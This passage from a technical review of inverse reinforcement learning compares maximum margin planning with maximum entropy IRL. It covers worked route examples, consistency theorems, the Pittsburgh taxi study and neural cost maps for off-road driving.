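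Let $g$ be the cost of A minus the cost of D. The features of B lie exactly halfway between those of D and A, so B always costs $g/2$ more than D. Its margin violation is always half that of the other alternative, which leaves these hinge losses:

$$h_D=\max(0,\,4-g),\qquad h_A=\max(0,\,6+g).$$

If 60% of the drivers take D, the objective is $0.6h_D+0.4h_A$, apart from the penalty on large weights. It falls until $g=4$ and then rises. With a light penalty, MMP therefore makes A cost 4 more than D, and the planner always takes D. The gap would be the same with a majority of 51% or 99%, because 4 is the loss of route A. A majority for A would move the minimum to $g=-6$.

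With an even split, the objective equals 5 for all $g$ between $-6$ and $4$. The penalty alone then determines the weights and pulls them to zero, where all three routes tie. If both weights must be at least 0.1, D has a cost of 0.6 and A has a cost of 0.4, so the planner takes A only because it has fewer cells.

With a 60/40 split, always taking D is sensible if the aim is to name the most popular route, but it has no advantage over always taking A in terms of loss, since both give an average of 2.4. If 55% of drivers took D, always taking A would give an average loss of 2.2, compared with 2.7 for always taking D, yet the hinge objective would still favour D. Later theorems on consistency address this mismatch.

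### The least committed distribution

Ziebart and colleagues went back to Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the demonstrated features, but they matched them with a probability distribution over paths. Write $p(P)$ for the probability of path $P$, $f_P$ for its summed features, and $\tilde f$ for the average summed features of the demonstrations. The distribution has to satisfy

$$\sum_P p(P)\,f_P=\tilde f,\qquad \sum_P p(P)=1 .$$

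Many distributions over paths match the feature averages $\tilde f$. With the 60/40 split, $\tilde f$ is 3.6 road cells and 1.6 grass cells. Taking D 60% of the time and A 40% gives these averages, but so does taking D 20% of the time and B 80%. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, $-\sum_P p(P)\log p(P)$, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over paths. This choice follows a principle that Jaynes proposed in 1957 and adds no preference between paths beyond what the feature averages require.

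To find the distribution, attach a vector of multipliers $w$ to the feature constraint and a multiplier $\nu$ to the other one:

$$-\sum_P p(P)\log p(P)-w^\top\Big(\sum_P p(P)f_P-\tilde f\Big)-\nu\Big(\sum_P p(P)-1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(P)$ to zero gives $-\log p(P)-1-w^\top f_P-\nu=0$, and therefore

$$p(P)=\frac{e^{-w^\top f_P}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_P e^{-w^\top f_P}.$$

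The multipliers are the cost weights. Paths of equal cost have equal probability, and each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by $e$ (about 2.7). If actions have deterministic outcomes, the model is a conditional random field whose outputs are whole paths.

The same weights maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The average negative log-probability of a demonstrated path is $w^\top\tilde f+\log Z(w)$, which is convex in $w$. Its gradient is $\tilde f-\sum_P p(P)f_P$, which is zero exactly when the model's expected features match the demonstrated average. The model therefore keeps the performance guarantee of feature matching, which MMP lacks.

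In the example, let $x=e^{-g/2}$. The probabilities of D, B and A are then in the ratio $1:x:x^2$, and matching the features requires

$$\frac{1+x/2}{1+x+x^2}=0.6 .$$

The solution is $x\approx0.74$, or $g\approx0.61$. The table compares the two methods for three different splits.

| Drivers taking D | MMP: extra cost of A | Maximum entropy: extra cost of A | Maximum entropy: probabilities of D, B, A |
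|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | anything from −6 to 4 | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 60% | 4 | 0.61 | 0.44, 0.32, 0.24 |
| 90% | 4 | 3.45 | 0.83, 0.15, 0.03 |

The maximum entropy costs reflect how strongly the drivers favour D. But at 60/40 the model also puts about a third of the probability on B, a route nobody took. The features of B are exactly the average of the features of D and A, so its cost is always midway between theirs. An engineer could fix this by adding a feature that counts changes between road and grass. Only B has such a change, so matching the new feature drives the probability of B to zero and leaves 60% for D and 40% for A. Maximum entropy IRL therefore still requires someone to choose suitable features.

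It also doesn't always determine the weights. Any weights that make A cost 0.61 more than D produce the same probabilities on this map, but they may produce different ones on other maps. If every driver takes D, no finite weights match the features, because the other two routes always have some probability. Without a penalty or early stopping, training would increase the cost gap forever, whereas MMP stops at a gap of 4.

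### One plan or all of them

For a single demonstration, the two methods follow these gradients:

$$\underbrace{F_i\mu_i-F_i\mu_i^*}_{\text{MMP}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{F_i\mu_i-\sum_P p(P)\,f_P}_{\text{maximum entropy}}$$

MMP subtracts the features of the lowest-cost loss-augmented path from those of the demonstrated path, while maximum entropy IRL subtracts the average features of all paths. Suppose the weights are 1 for road and 1.5 for grass, so that every route has cost 6, and the driver took D. Loss-augmented planning returns A, so MMP's difference is $(6,0)-(0,4)=(6,-4)$. The average over the three equally likely routes is $(3,2)$, so the maximum entropy difference is $(3,-2)$. As D's cost falls, MMP's difference stays the same size until the margin holds, then drops to zero, while the maximum entropy difference shrinks gradually and never quite reaches zero.

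Finding one path takes one run of the planner, whereas averaging over all paths requires dynamic programming over the whole map. For actions with certain outcomes, the algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues works as follows:

1. Set $Z$ to 1 at the goal.
2. Work backwards with $Z(s)=\sum_a e^{-c(s,a)}Z(s')$, where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. Repeat this for a fixed number of steps.
3. Give each action the probability $e^{-c(s,a)}Z(s')/Z(s)$.
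4. Work forwards from the start, following these probabilities, and add up the expected visits to each state.
5. Multiply the visits by the features to get the average to subtract.

On a road network with 900,000 possible moves between segments, like the one in the taxi study, 100 steps in each direction would take 180 million updates for a single destination. Ziebart and colleagues saved time by considering only a fixed class of reasonably good paths.

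The restriction also limited cycles, which can make the sum of route weights infinite even when every cost is positive. On a large grid with eight moves from each cell, the number of routes grows almost eightfold with each extra step, while a cost of 1 per step divides each route's weight by only about 2.7. The sum is finite if every step costs more than $\log 8\approx2.08$. MMP only requires that no cycle have a negative total cost.

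Writing $V(s)=-\log Z(s)$ turns step 2 into a soft version of ordinary planning, as Oh, in *Maximum Margin Planning Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, shows for rewards:

$$V(s)=-\log\sum_a e^{-(c(s,a)+V(s'))}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad v(s)=\min_a\big[c(s,a)+v(s')\big].$$

If two actions each lead to a total cost of 5, the soft value is 4.31, because having two good options makes reaching the goal more probable. If the totals are 5 and 10, the soft value is 4.99, close to the ordinary minimum of 5.

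When actions have random outcomes, the 2008 algorithm averages $Z$ over the possible next states. Ziebart and colleagues offered this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. Where the effect is large, the approximation is too optimistic. If an action leads with equal probability to remaining costs of 0 or 10, averaging $Z$ and taking the negative logarithm gives a cost of 0.69, almost as if the driver could choose the outcome. The following year, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, proposed an exact treatment. The version derived in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) averages $V$ instead, which gives the correct expected cost of 5, and keeps the soft minimum for the choice of action.

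### One formula for both objectives

Smith (2012), in *Probability and Structure in Natural Language Processing*, puts the competing objectives of structured prediction into a single formula. For a demonstrated path $P_i$, with costs in place of his scores, it is

$$J_{\beta,\gamma}(w)=\frac1\beta\log\sum_P\exp\Big(\beta\big[c(P_i)-c(P)+\gamma\,l(P)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the loss $l(P)$. As $\beta$ grows, the largest term dominates the sum, and the formula approaches the maximum of the expression in square brackets. With $\gamma=1$, this maximum is the structured hinge loss. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$, the formula is the negative log-probability that maximum entropy IRL minimises. For both methods, the gradient is the demonstrated features minus an average of path features, with each path weighted in proportion to $\exp(-\beta[c(P)-\gamma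 l(P)])$. At very high $\beta$, this average includes only the path that minimises $c(P)-\gamma l(P)$.

Of the other two combinations, a high $\beta$ without the loss gives the perceptron, and $\beta=1$ with the loss gives softmax-margin, which *Softmax-Margin CRFs* (Gimpel and Smith, 2010) took from speech recognition and described for structured models in general. Minimising each objective for the 60/40 split, without a penalty on the weights, gives the following results.

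| Objective | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Extra cost of A over D | Resulting choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | ∞ | 0 | 0 | all three routes tie |
| MMP | ∞ | 1 | 4 | always D |
| Maximum entropy | 1 | 0 | 0.61 | D 0.44, B 0.32, A 0.24 |
| Softmax-margin | 1 | 1 | 2.98 | D 0.78, B 0.18, A 0.04 |

Softmax-margin still assigns a probability to every route, but its probabilities are far from the drivers' 60/40 split because the loss separates the routes more than the drivers' choices justify.

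Gimpel and Smith's case for softmax-margin rests on bounds. For $\beta=\gamma=1$, the formula equals

$$-\log p(P_i)+\log\sum_P p(P)\,e^{l(P)} .$$

The second term is at least as large as the expected loss under the model, by Jensen's inequality. Neither term can be negative, so softmax-margin is an upper bound on both the negative log-probability and the expected loss. It is also an upper bound on the structured hinge loss, because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term. If the loss is a sum over parts, the computation is the same as for a conditional random field, with each part's loss added to its score during training. For planning, this would mean subtracting each cell's loss from its cost before running the soft dynamic programme.

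They compared the objectives on finding names in English news articles, using the same features and tuning each objective on separate data. Softmax-margin had an F1 score of 85.84, compared with 85.46 for likelihood training and 85.28 for max-margin training, which used the subgradient method of Ratliff and colleagues. Softmax-margin's advantage over both was statistically significant but small. In his lecture, Smith also advises students not to expect large differences between these objectives on supervised problems. The choice may matter more for routes, because two drivers can reasonably take different roads, whereas a sentence usually has one correct labelling.

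### Priors and likelihoods

*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) connects the two methods in a different way. It describes each as a search for the most probable reward function given the demonstrations, based on a prior belief about rewards and a measure of how well the rewards fit the demonstrations. Maximum entropy IRL has a uniform prior, and its fit is the log-probability of the demonstrations. MMP has a Gaussian prior, which corresponds to its penalty on $\|w\|^2$, and its fit is minus the amount by which the cost of the demonstrations exceeds that of the lowest-cost plan.

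This equivalence holds only for MMP without its loss, which is the perceptron case of the shared formula. When MMP squares the hinge loss, the equivalence also needs a change of sign, because the formula would otherwise favour a worse fit. The likelihood it assigns to MMP, $e^{-(c(P_i)-\min_P c(P))}$, does not sum to 1 over all paths. Dividing it by its sum gives exactly $e^{-c(P_i)}/Z$, the maximum entropy model. So in the simplest case, without the loss and the priors, the two methods differ only in whether they normalise.

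Choi and Kim compared the methods on simulated grids where moves sometimes went in a random direction. The training data were 10 runs of 50 steps each by an optimal expert. They measured how much value was lost by planning with the learned rewards instead of the true ones. Across six settings, the average loss was 8.9 to 16.3 for MMP and 0.3 to 2.9 for maximum entropy IRL. Adding a Gaussian prior to maximum entropy IRL changed its loss to 0.2 to 1.9, so the prior cannot explain MMP's poor results, which Choi and Kim attribute to the small training set.

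MMP's learned weights were nevertheless closer to the true ones than those of plain maximum entropy IRL. This is less impressive than it sounds because the true weights were small random numbers around zero. If the 0.1 that Choi and Kim give as the variance is really the standard deviation, all-zero weights would produce about the same errors as MMP.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

For the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They fitted the traces to a network of over 300,000 road segments and cut them into about 13,000 trips. After discarding trips that were too short, too noisy or too cyclic, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. The 22 features were the miles driven on roads of each type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns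 of each kind.

Each model predicted the route of each test trip from its start and destination. The first measure is the average share of the distance on which the predicted and actual routes agreed. The second is the share of trips on which they agreed for at least 90% of the distance. The third is the average log-probability of the actual route, for models that provide one.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Log-probability |
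|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, from road speeds | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| MMP | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The action-based model gives each turn a probability that depends on the lowest cost of reaching the destination after that turn. The model suffers from label bias, as did the early sequence models that conditional random fields replaced. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the destination, and two of them share their first road. The action-based model gives those two routes a probability of 25% each and the other route 50%, while the maximum entropy model gives all three the same probability, one third.

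Maximum entropy IRL matched 3.5 percentage points more of the distance than MMP and 6.4 points more of the trips (about 475). This gain is moderate, but larger than MMP's gain over predicting the fastest route. Ziebart and colleagues report that the maximum entropy model's improvements are significant at the 1% level.

The comparison uses the same roads, trips and task throughout, and every learned model has linear costs, but it doesn't isolate the training objective. Ziebart and colleagues do not state which loss MMP used or how they tuned it, and they trained the maximum entropy model on its restricted class of paths with an optimiser that favours weights near zero. A different loss or penalty might have narrowed the gap. Still, the result is what one would expect from the split example, since the 25 drivers surely disagreed about some routes and the features left out traffic and time of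 day. When Ziebart and colleagues later added such context, their model matched 82.6% of the distance, a gain about as large as the gap between the two objectives.

The probabilities also allow predictions that MMP cannot make, such as where a driver is going. If a taxi has driven from $a$ to $b$, Bayes' theorem gives each possible destination $d$ a probability proportional to

$$\frac{Z(b\to d)}{Z(a\to d)}\;P(d),$$

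where $Z(b\to d)$ sums $e^{-\text{cost}}$ over all routes from $b$ to $d$, and $P(d)$ is the destination's probability before the trip. A taxi that has driven west has usually made an eastern destination more expensive to reach, so the fraction for that destination is small.

The ranking in the Pittsburgh table may not hold in general. Choi and Kim (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods on 1,861 trips by 20 taxis in San Francisco. Maximum entropy IRL predicted the drivers' behaviour less accurately than a simple heuristic that set rewards from how often each feature occurred in the training trips. A Bayesian method did better than both, although it was built on the action-based model, which had done worse than maximum entropy IRL in Pittsburgh. The study did not include MMP.

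## 2007 to today: tests and theory on suboptimal and ambiguous demonstrations

Teaching materials differ on how well MMP handles imperfect experts. In their 2026 textbook, Gammelli and colleagues list as an advantage that slack variables keep MMP effective when the expert is noisy or suboptimal. Naireen Hussain's course slides on Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper say that MMP "suffers" when the expert is suboptimal, and give this as a reason to use maximum entropy IRL.

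The textbook compares MMP with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which has no slack, while the slides compare it with a model that gives every route a probability. Slack lets training tolerate a broken margin, but it doesn't model why the expert broke it or how often this will happen again. Whether that matters depends on what is wrong with the demonstrations.

### Slips, biases, ties and disagreements

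An expert may make random slips, have a consistent bias, or choose among several equally good plans. Experts may also differ in their preferences. For a simple example, suppose a map offers two routes, the loss is 1 for the wrong route, and the penalty on large weights is light.

Random mistakes by the demonstrator do little harm here. Suppose a driver prefers the motorway but misses the turning on one trip in five and ends up on the coast road. MMP assigns the coast road a cost 1 higher than the motorway's, and maximum entropy IRL assigns it a cost $\log 4\approx1.39$ higher. Both planners take the motorway, as the driver intended. Only the maximum entropy model also predicts that the driver will take the coast road 20% of the time.

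A consistent bias is harder to handle because it cannot be distinguished from a preference using choices alone. If every driver avoids a tunnel because of roadworks that ended years ago, both methods learn to give the tunnel a low reward. Correcting this requires outside information, such as travel times or the energy readings that Gan and colleagues used to rank demonstrations for the Mini Cheetah. Normalisation helped on Crusher because the team knew that people tend to draw paths that are too long.

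Some biases don't fit any cost function, and MMP and maximum entropy IRL both treat these as noise. For example, the driver always takes the 11-cell route on a map with routes of 10, 11 and 20 cells. MMP gave each cell a cost of 1 and chose the 10-cell route. Maximum entropy IRL has to match the driver's average length of 11 cells, which requires a cost of about 0.22 per cell. It then gives the three routes probabilities of 52%, 42% and 6%.

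If two routes are equally good, a driver might choose between them by tossing a coin. In 100 trips, the chance of an exact 50/50 split is only about 8%. Otherwise the driver takes one route more often, and MMP learns a cost gap of 1 in that route's favour, unless the penalty on large weights outweighs the small majority. For a 55/45 split, maximum entropy IRL learns a gap of 0.20, which shrinks towards zero as the number of trips grows. MMP's error is harmless on this map, but the learned weights also apply to other maps, where the routes may not be equally good.

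Neither method represents experts with different preferences. Suppose that 60% of drivers always keep to the road, 40% always cut across the grass, and both routes are ten cells long. MMP always predicts the road. Maximum entropy IRL makes the grass route cost $\log1.5\approx0.41$ more, which reproduces the 60/40 split. But on a map where both routes are 100 cells long, the cost gap is ten times as large, and the model predicts that 98% of drivers will take the road, when the true share is still 60%. The error arises because the model represents two groups with firm preferences as one group with a weak preference. Fitting a separate cost function to each group would solve this if the engineer knows which group each driver belongs to.

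### Three routes without a majority

With two routes, one always has at least half the demonstrations. With three, MMP may not learn which route is most popular. Suppose that 40% of drivers take route A, 30% take B and 30% take C, that the loss is 1 for any wrong route, and that the features allow training to adjust each route's cost separately. The hinge loss of a demonstration is then 1 plus its own cost minus the cost of the cheapest other route, or zero if this sum is negative.

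If all three routes have the same cost, every demonstration has a hinge loss of 1. If A costs 1 less than the others, the hinge loss is 0 for each demonstration of A and 2 for each demonstration of B or C, which averages $0.6\times2=1.2$. Equal costs give a lower average loss, so training leads to a tie that the planner has to break arbitrarily. A random choice is wrong on 67% of trips, whereas always taking A would be wrong on 60%.

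The same calculation works for any number of routes. Let $c_1$ be the cost of the cheapest route, $c_2$ the cost of the next cheapest, and $p_1$ the share of drivers who take the cheapest. A demonstration of the cheapest route has a hinge loss of at least $1-(c_2-c_1)$, and every other demonstration has one of at least $1+(c_2-c_1)$, so

$$\text{average hinge loss}\;\ge\;1+(1-2p_1)(c_2-c_1).$$

If no route has half the demonstrations, the right-hand side is never below 1, the value that equal costs give. If 52% of the demonstrations take A and 24% take each of the other two routes, making A's cost 1 lower than the others' reduces the average to 0.96, and MMP learns the right preference.

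The log loss, which maximum entropy IRL minimises, has no such threshold. It is lowest when the model's probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%, so B and C each have a cost $\log(4/3)\approx0.29$ higher than A's, and the planner chooses A.

### When margin training is consistent

Statisticians call a training loss Fisher consistent if minimising its expected value always leads to a prediction with the lowest expected real loss, whatever the true probabilities of the outputs. The definition assumes unlimited data and no restrictions on how outputs are scored. *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines* (Liu, 2007) reviews several extensions of the SVM to more than two classes and proposes two ways to repair the inconsistent ones, either adding bounds to the constraints or capping the hinge loss.

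Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, credit Liu with the one-half threshold for a loss of 0 or 1 and extend the analysis to other losses. They assume that the loss is symmetric, so that mistaking one output for another is as bad as the reverse. They prove that margin training can be consistent only if the loss is a distance and every three outputs $y_1,y_2,y_3$ have some output $z$ that lies between each pair:

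$$L(y_i,y_j)=L(y_i,z)+L(z,y_j)\qquad\text{for each pair } i\neq j.$$

Ratings from 1 to 5 satisfy this necessary condition if the loss is the difference between two ratings, because the middle one of any three lies between the others. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that margin training is consistent for this loss and for any other loss that measures distance along the branches of a tree. It remains open whether their necessary condition is also sufficient.

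Paths usually fail the condition. Suppose every route on a map has the same length, three of them share no cells, and the loss counts cells off the demonstrated route. An output between each pair would have to share half its cells with each of the three, which is impossible. If routes differ in length, this loss isn't even symmetric. In the earlier example, the loss between routes D and A was 4 one way and 6 the other.

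The most useful positive result for planning comes from Nowak-Vila and colleagues, who show that margin training is consistent if the loss is a distance and some output has a probability of at least one half. In the earlier example, 55% of drivers took D, but always predicting A gave a lower average loss. This does not contradict the result, because the loss in that example was not symmetric and therefore not a distance.

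### Outliers and linear costs

Log loss keeps its advantage only when training can set each plan's cost freely. In *Generalization Bounds and Consistency for Latent Structural Probit and Ramp Loss*, McAllester and Keshet (2011) instead judge a loss by whether training finds the best weights for a fixed set of features. They point out that neither log loss nor hinge loss is consistent by this standard, and that no other nontrivial convex loss can be. Under such losses, outliers can shift the learned weights even when they don't affect which weights are best.

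For example, suppose distance is the only feature and each of 100 trips offers two routes. On 99 trips, the driver takes the shorter route, by 1 km. On the other trip, a lost driver takes a route 200 km longer than necessary. Any positive cost per kilometre predicts 99 trips correctly. But raising the cost slightly above zero adds 200 units of loss on the lost driver's trip for every 99 it removes from the other trips combined. Both hinge loss and log loss are therefore lowest at a negative cost per kilometre, which gets 99 trips wrong. In practice, a floor on the costs would stop the weight at a small positive value, but with more features the outlier could also distort the ratios between their weights.

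McAllester and Keshet prove that two other losses are consistent in their sense. The ramp loss replaces the cost of the demonstration in the structured hinge loss with the lowest cost of any plan:

$$\min_P c(P)-\min_P\big[c(P)-l(P)\big].$$

The penalty for one demonstration can never exceed the largest possible loss, so a driver who got lost has limited influence on training. Each training step runs the planner twice, once with ordinary costs and once with augmented costs, and compares the features of the two plans. The demonstration affects training only through the loss $l$, so the method would still make sense for a path that the robot could not follow, such as one drawn through cells that its planner cannot connect.

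The probit loss is the average real loss after adding random Gaussian noise to the weights. As the amount of data grows, training with either probit or ramp loss approaches the lowest loss that any linear predictor can achieve. This guarantee applies to a predictor that keeps adding noise to its weights. For weights of a given length, the error terms in the bounds shrink roughly in proportion to $1/n$ for probit loss and $1/n^{1/3}$ for ramp loss, where $n$ is the number of examples. McAllester and Keshet caution that these are only upper bounds, and they expect ramp loss to be more practical because it is easier to optimise. Neither loss is convex, so training may stop at a poor local minimum.

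### Repairing the margin

Nowak-Vila and colleagues offer a repair that stays convex. One can write the structured hinge loss as a maximum over all probability distributions $q$ on the outputs. Their restricted version considers only the distributions under which the demonstrated output is the best prediction. For plans it is

$$c(P_i)-\min_{q\in\Delta(P_i)}\sum_P q(P)\big[c(P)-l(P)\big],$$

where $\Delta(P_i)$ is the set of distributions under which predicting $P_i$ gives the lowest expected loss. In the 40/30/30 example, a demonstration of A only has to compete with mixtures that give A at least as much probability as either alternative.

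| Training loss | Average with equal costs | Average with A cheaper by 1 | Gap in A's favour that minimises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured hinge | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Restricted margin | 0.67 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ramp | 1 | 0.6 | 1 or more |
| Log | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.29 |

The restricted version is consistent whenever the ordinary one is, or whenever every best prediction has some chance of being correct. The second condition can fail for routes, because a compromise route that nobody drives may have the lowest average loss. Ziebart and other researchers developed another version, the max-min-margin loss, which is always consistent, but each evaluation requires solving a game between a distribution and a prediction.

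The restricted version is computationally harder to use in practice because it requires a search over distributions of plans instead of one run of A*. Nowak-Vila and colleagues leave open whether efficient algorithms exist for particular structured problems.

A cheaper compromise is to blend the two familiar losses. Shi, Reid and colleagues (2014), in *A Hybrid Loss for Multiclass and Structured Prediction*, give the log loss a share $\alpha$ and the hinge loss the rest. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two likeliest outputs and $p_1$ is below one half, they state that the blend picks the right output when

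$$\alpha>1-\frac{p_1-p_2}{1-2p_1}.$$

For the 40/30/30 split, this gives a threshold of one half, which is too low. Raising the costs of B and C by a small amount $g$ increases the average hinge loss by $0.2g$ but lowers the log loss by only about $0.067g$, so the log loss must make up more than three quarters of the blend. The proof omits the case where a third output ties with the two it compares. The blend still works if the log loss has a larger share. Shi and colleagues report that the blend typically did at least as well as either loss alone in experiments that included text chunking and recognising human actions.

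Guarantees that also cover limited data and a restricted set of predictors are harder to obtain. In 2023, Mao, Mohri and Zhong showed that widely used structured losses have no nontrivial guarantee of this kind and designed new families of losses that have one.

### Whether the defect matters in practice

These theorems require the right prediction for every possible distribution, but a robot encounters only some of those distributions. If an operator draws one sensible path per map and would draw nearly the same path again, a margin method has a clear majority to learn from. A robot that only needs to follow the most popular route doesn't need the probabilities that margin methods leave out.

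Even a consistent driver may not take the same whole path on a majority of trips, though. A driver who makes the intended choice 99% of the time at each of 100 junctions completes the intended route on only 37% of trips, and the rest are spread over many slightly different routes. The majority theorem then no longer applies, but MMP may still work. Most of the alternatives differ from the intended route in only a few cells, so the margins between them are small, and the shared features may still lead it to the right costs. The 40/30/30 failure is more worrying for a city with several distinct, popular ways across town than for a robot learning from one careful operator.

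### Likelihood training in grids and sailing boats

The Pittsburgh taxi study compared MMP with maximum entropy IRL on routes that drivers chose themselves. Other comparisons of likelihood training with alternative methods used cleaner demonstrations. In *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2009), Neu and Szepesvári applied IRL methods to parsing, with the correct parse tree as the demonstration. In *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin credit them with showing that structured prediction and IRL are equivalent under certain conditions. Parsing is a poor test of how these methods handle experts who disagree, because the training data normally give one correct tree per sentence.

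Ratia and colleagues compared an action-based likelihood method, like the one in the taxi study, with two other methods. Policy matching, from Neu and Szepesvári's 2007 paper, minimises the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities. MWAL, by Syed and Schapire, treats feature matching as a game. The comparison did not include MMP or maximum entropy IRL.

On a grid with a narrow passage beside a pit, the expert scored 0.996, the likelihood method 0.987, and the other two methods more than 0.95, averaged over ten runs. On a second grid, where the agent had to follow paths to a goal, all three methods came close to the expert's score of 0.936.

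The learners differed much more clearly on a sailing problem, in which a boat had to reach a goal quickly while the wind changed at random. They were trained on 5,120 expert trajectories in each of ten runs. The expert's total reward was −11.76.

| Method | Total reward | States with the same action as the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −11.76 | 93.9% |
| Policy matching | −1,630 | 90.9% |
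| MWAL | −15,440 | 83.9% |

Policy matching agreed with the expert almost as often as the likelihood method did, but its total penalty was about 140 times as large. Ratia and colleagues trace most of the lost reward to a few wrong actions that sent the boat into the wind, each of which had a reward of −100,000. A margin method whose loss counted every wrong action equally would give no extra weight to these mistakes.

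The size of the gap depends partly on that extreme reward, and the ranking of the other methods was unstable. With a faster approximation to the gradient, MWAL's result improved to −395 while policy matching fell to −2,035, and Ratia and colleagues could not explain MWAL's improvement. The fastest approximation cut the likelihood method's running time from 332 seconds to 35. The method scored −11.76 with every approximation they tried, which is good evidence that it is stable on these problems. But the expert was nearly optimal throughout, so the experiment does not test which method handles bad demonstrations best.

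Ratia and colleagues also criticise the common practice of testing on randomly chosen true rewards, because such problems have little structure and a learner can do well just by finding the goal. Choi and Kim's grid comparison, in which MMP did much worse than maximum entropy IRL, also used random reward weights, so that gap may not hold on maps with roads and obstacles.

### When the exponential model is wrong

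Probabilistic methods replace the margin with an assumption about how people make mistakes. Skalse and Abate's warning that the true relationship between preferences and behaviour is complex applies to them with particular force. The exponential model of maximum entropy IRL can also include a temperature $\eta$, the inverse of the $\beta$ in Smith's formula:

$$p(P)\;\propto\;e^{-c(P)/\eta}.$$

As the temperature approaches zero, the expert always takes the optimal plan, and at very high temperatures the expert chooses at random. If training can scale the weights freely, the temperature doesn't affect the predictions, because halving it has the same effect as doubling the weights. The temperature does matter if the scale is constrained, for example by a penalty on large weights or by Ratia and colleagues' requirement that the weights add up to 1.

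The temperature $\eta$ also matters if engineers combine the learned costs with costs in known units. Suppose a driver takes a gravel road instead of a paved one on 10% of trips. The learned extra cost of gravel is $\eta\log 9$, which is 2.2 at a temperature of 1 and 0.22 at a temperature of 0.1. Both temperatures fit the demonstrations equally well. But if the paved road now has a toll of 1, the planner pays the toll at a temperature of 1 and takes the gravel road at 0.1.

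Using a single temperature also assumes that all experts are equally careful. A professional and a novice might want the same thing but take the better of two routes on 99% and 60% of trips, respectively. Fitting the model to each person separately then gives cost gaps of 4.6 and 0.41 between the routes, so the difference in skill appears as a difference in preferences.

Trip length causes another problem, because the model's predictions depend only on the difference between the two routes' costs. At a cost of 1 per minute, it predicts that 27% of drivers will choose an 11-minute route over a 10-minute one, and the same share a 121-minute route over a 120-minute one. If drivers hardly notice a minute on a two-hour trip, no single cost per minute fits both choices.

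Overlapping routes distort the probabilities even when the costs are right. Suppose the motorway and the coast road cost the same, so each has a probability of one half. Now suppose the coast road gains a loop through a village that costs the same as the stretch it bypasses. The model counts the two versions as separate routes and gives each of the three routes a probability of one third, so the coast road's total rises to two thirds. With ten such versions, it would be ten elevenths, although drivers have no new reason to go that way.

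Maximum entropy IRL gives equally good routes equal probabilities, which Hussain's slides present as an advantage over action-based models. This is an advantage when there are three really different routes, but if two of them are nearly the same road, it is more sensible to give those two 25% each and the third 50%, as the action-based model does.

Overlap can also distort the learned costs. If half the drivers still take the motorway and the other half spread evenly over ten versions of the coast road, training has to assign each version a cost $\log 10\approx2.3$ higher than the motorway's to reproduce the split. Dense street grids contain many near-duplicate routes, so their learned costs would be higher than the costs drivers actually perceive, unless other features account for the difference. MMP avoids this problem because adding another version of a route at the same cost doesn't change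 the lowest cost.

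## 2015 to today: neural cost maps for off-road driving

LEARCH built a cost function from many small regressors, and engineers had to compute the features of every cell. Since 2015, much of the work on off-road driving has instead used a neural network that maps a grid of sensor data to the whole cost map. Training usually starts from the maximum entropy objective, though some recent systems depart from it.

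### Passing visitation counts back through a network

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the method. Let $c_\theta(s)$ be the cost that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to cell $s$. Write $\mu_D(s)$ for the demonstrated visits to that cell and $\mathbb E[\mu(s)]$ for the visits the model expects. If $J$ is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations, the chain rule gives

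$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}=\sum_s\underbrace{\big(\mu_D(s)-\mathbb E[\mu(s)]\big)}_{\text{from planning}}\;\underbrace{\frac{\partial c_\theta(s)}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{from the network}} .$$

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute how each weight affects a network's output, supplies the second factor. If the cost is linear, that factor is the cell's feature vector, and the formula reduces to the feature difference of Ziebart and colleagues. Each training step works as follows:

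1. Run the network on the sensor grid to get a cost map.
2. Use soft dynamic programming on this map to find the expected visits to each cell.
3. Subtract them from the demonstrated visits, cell by cell.
4. Send the differences back through the network and change its weights, so that costs fall where the expert went more often than the model expected and rise where the expert went less often.

In the three-route example, all routes cost 6 when a road cell costs 1 and a grass cell 1.5, so each has a probability of one third. The driver took D. Route B shares D's first three road cells and A's last two grass cells. The driver's visits minus the expected visits are therefore 1/3 for each of D's first three cells, 2/3 for each of its last three, −1/3 for each of A's first two grass cells and −2/3 for each of its last two. These differences sum to 3 for road and −2 for grass, as in linear training.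 But the network receives them cell by cell and can give two road cells different costs if their surroundings differ.

LEARCH also used visitation differences, as labels for each new regressor. With a neural network, training adjusts a single function, so the robot doesn't have to evaluate a sum of regressors that grows with every round. Convolutional layers also compute a cell's cost from a patch of cells around it, so the network can learn the blurs and slope measures that engineers used to supply. None of this requires the maximum entropy objective, because the visits of MMP's loss-augmented plan could replace $\mathbb E[\mu]$.

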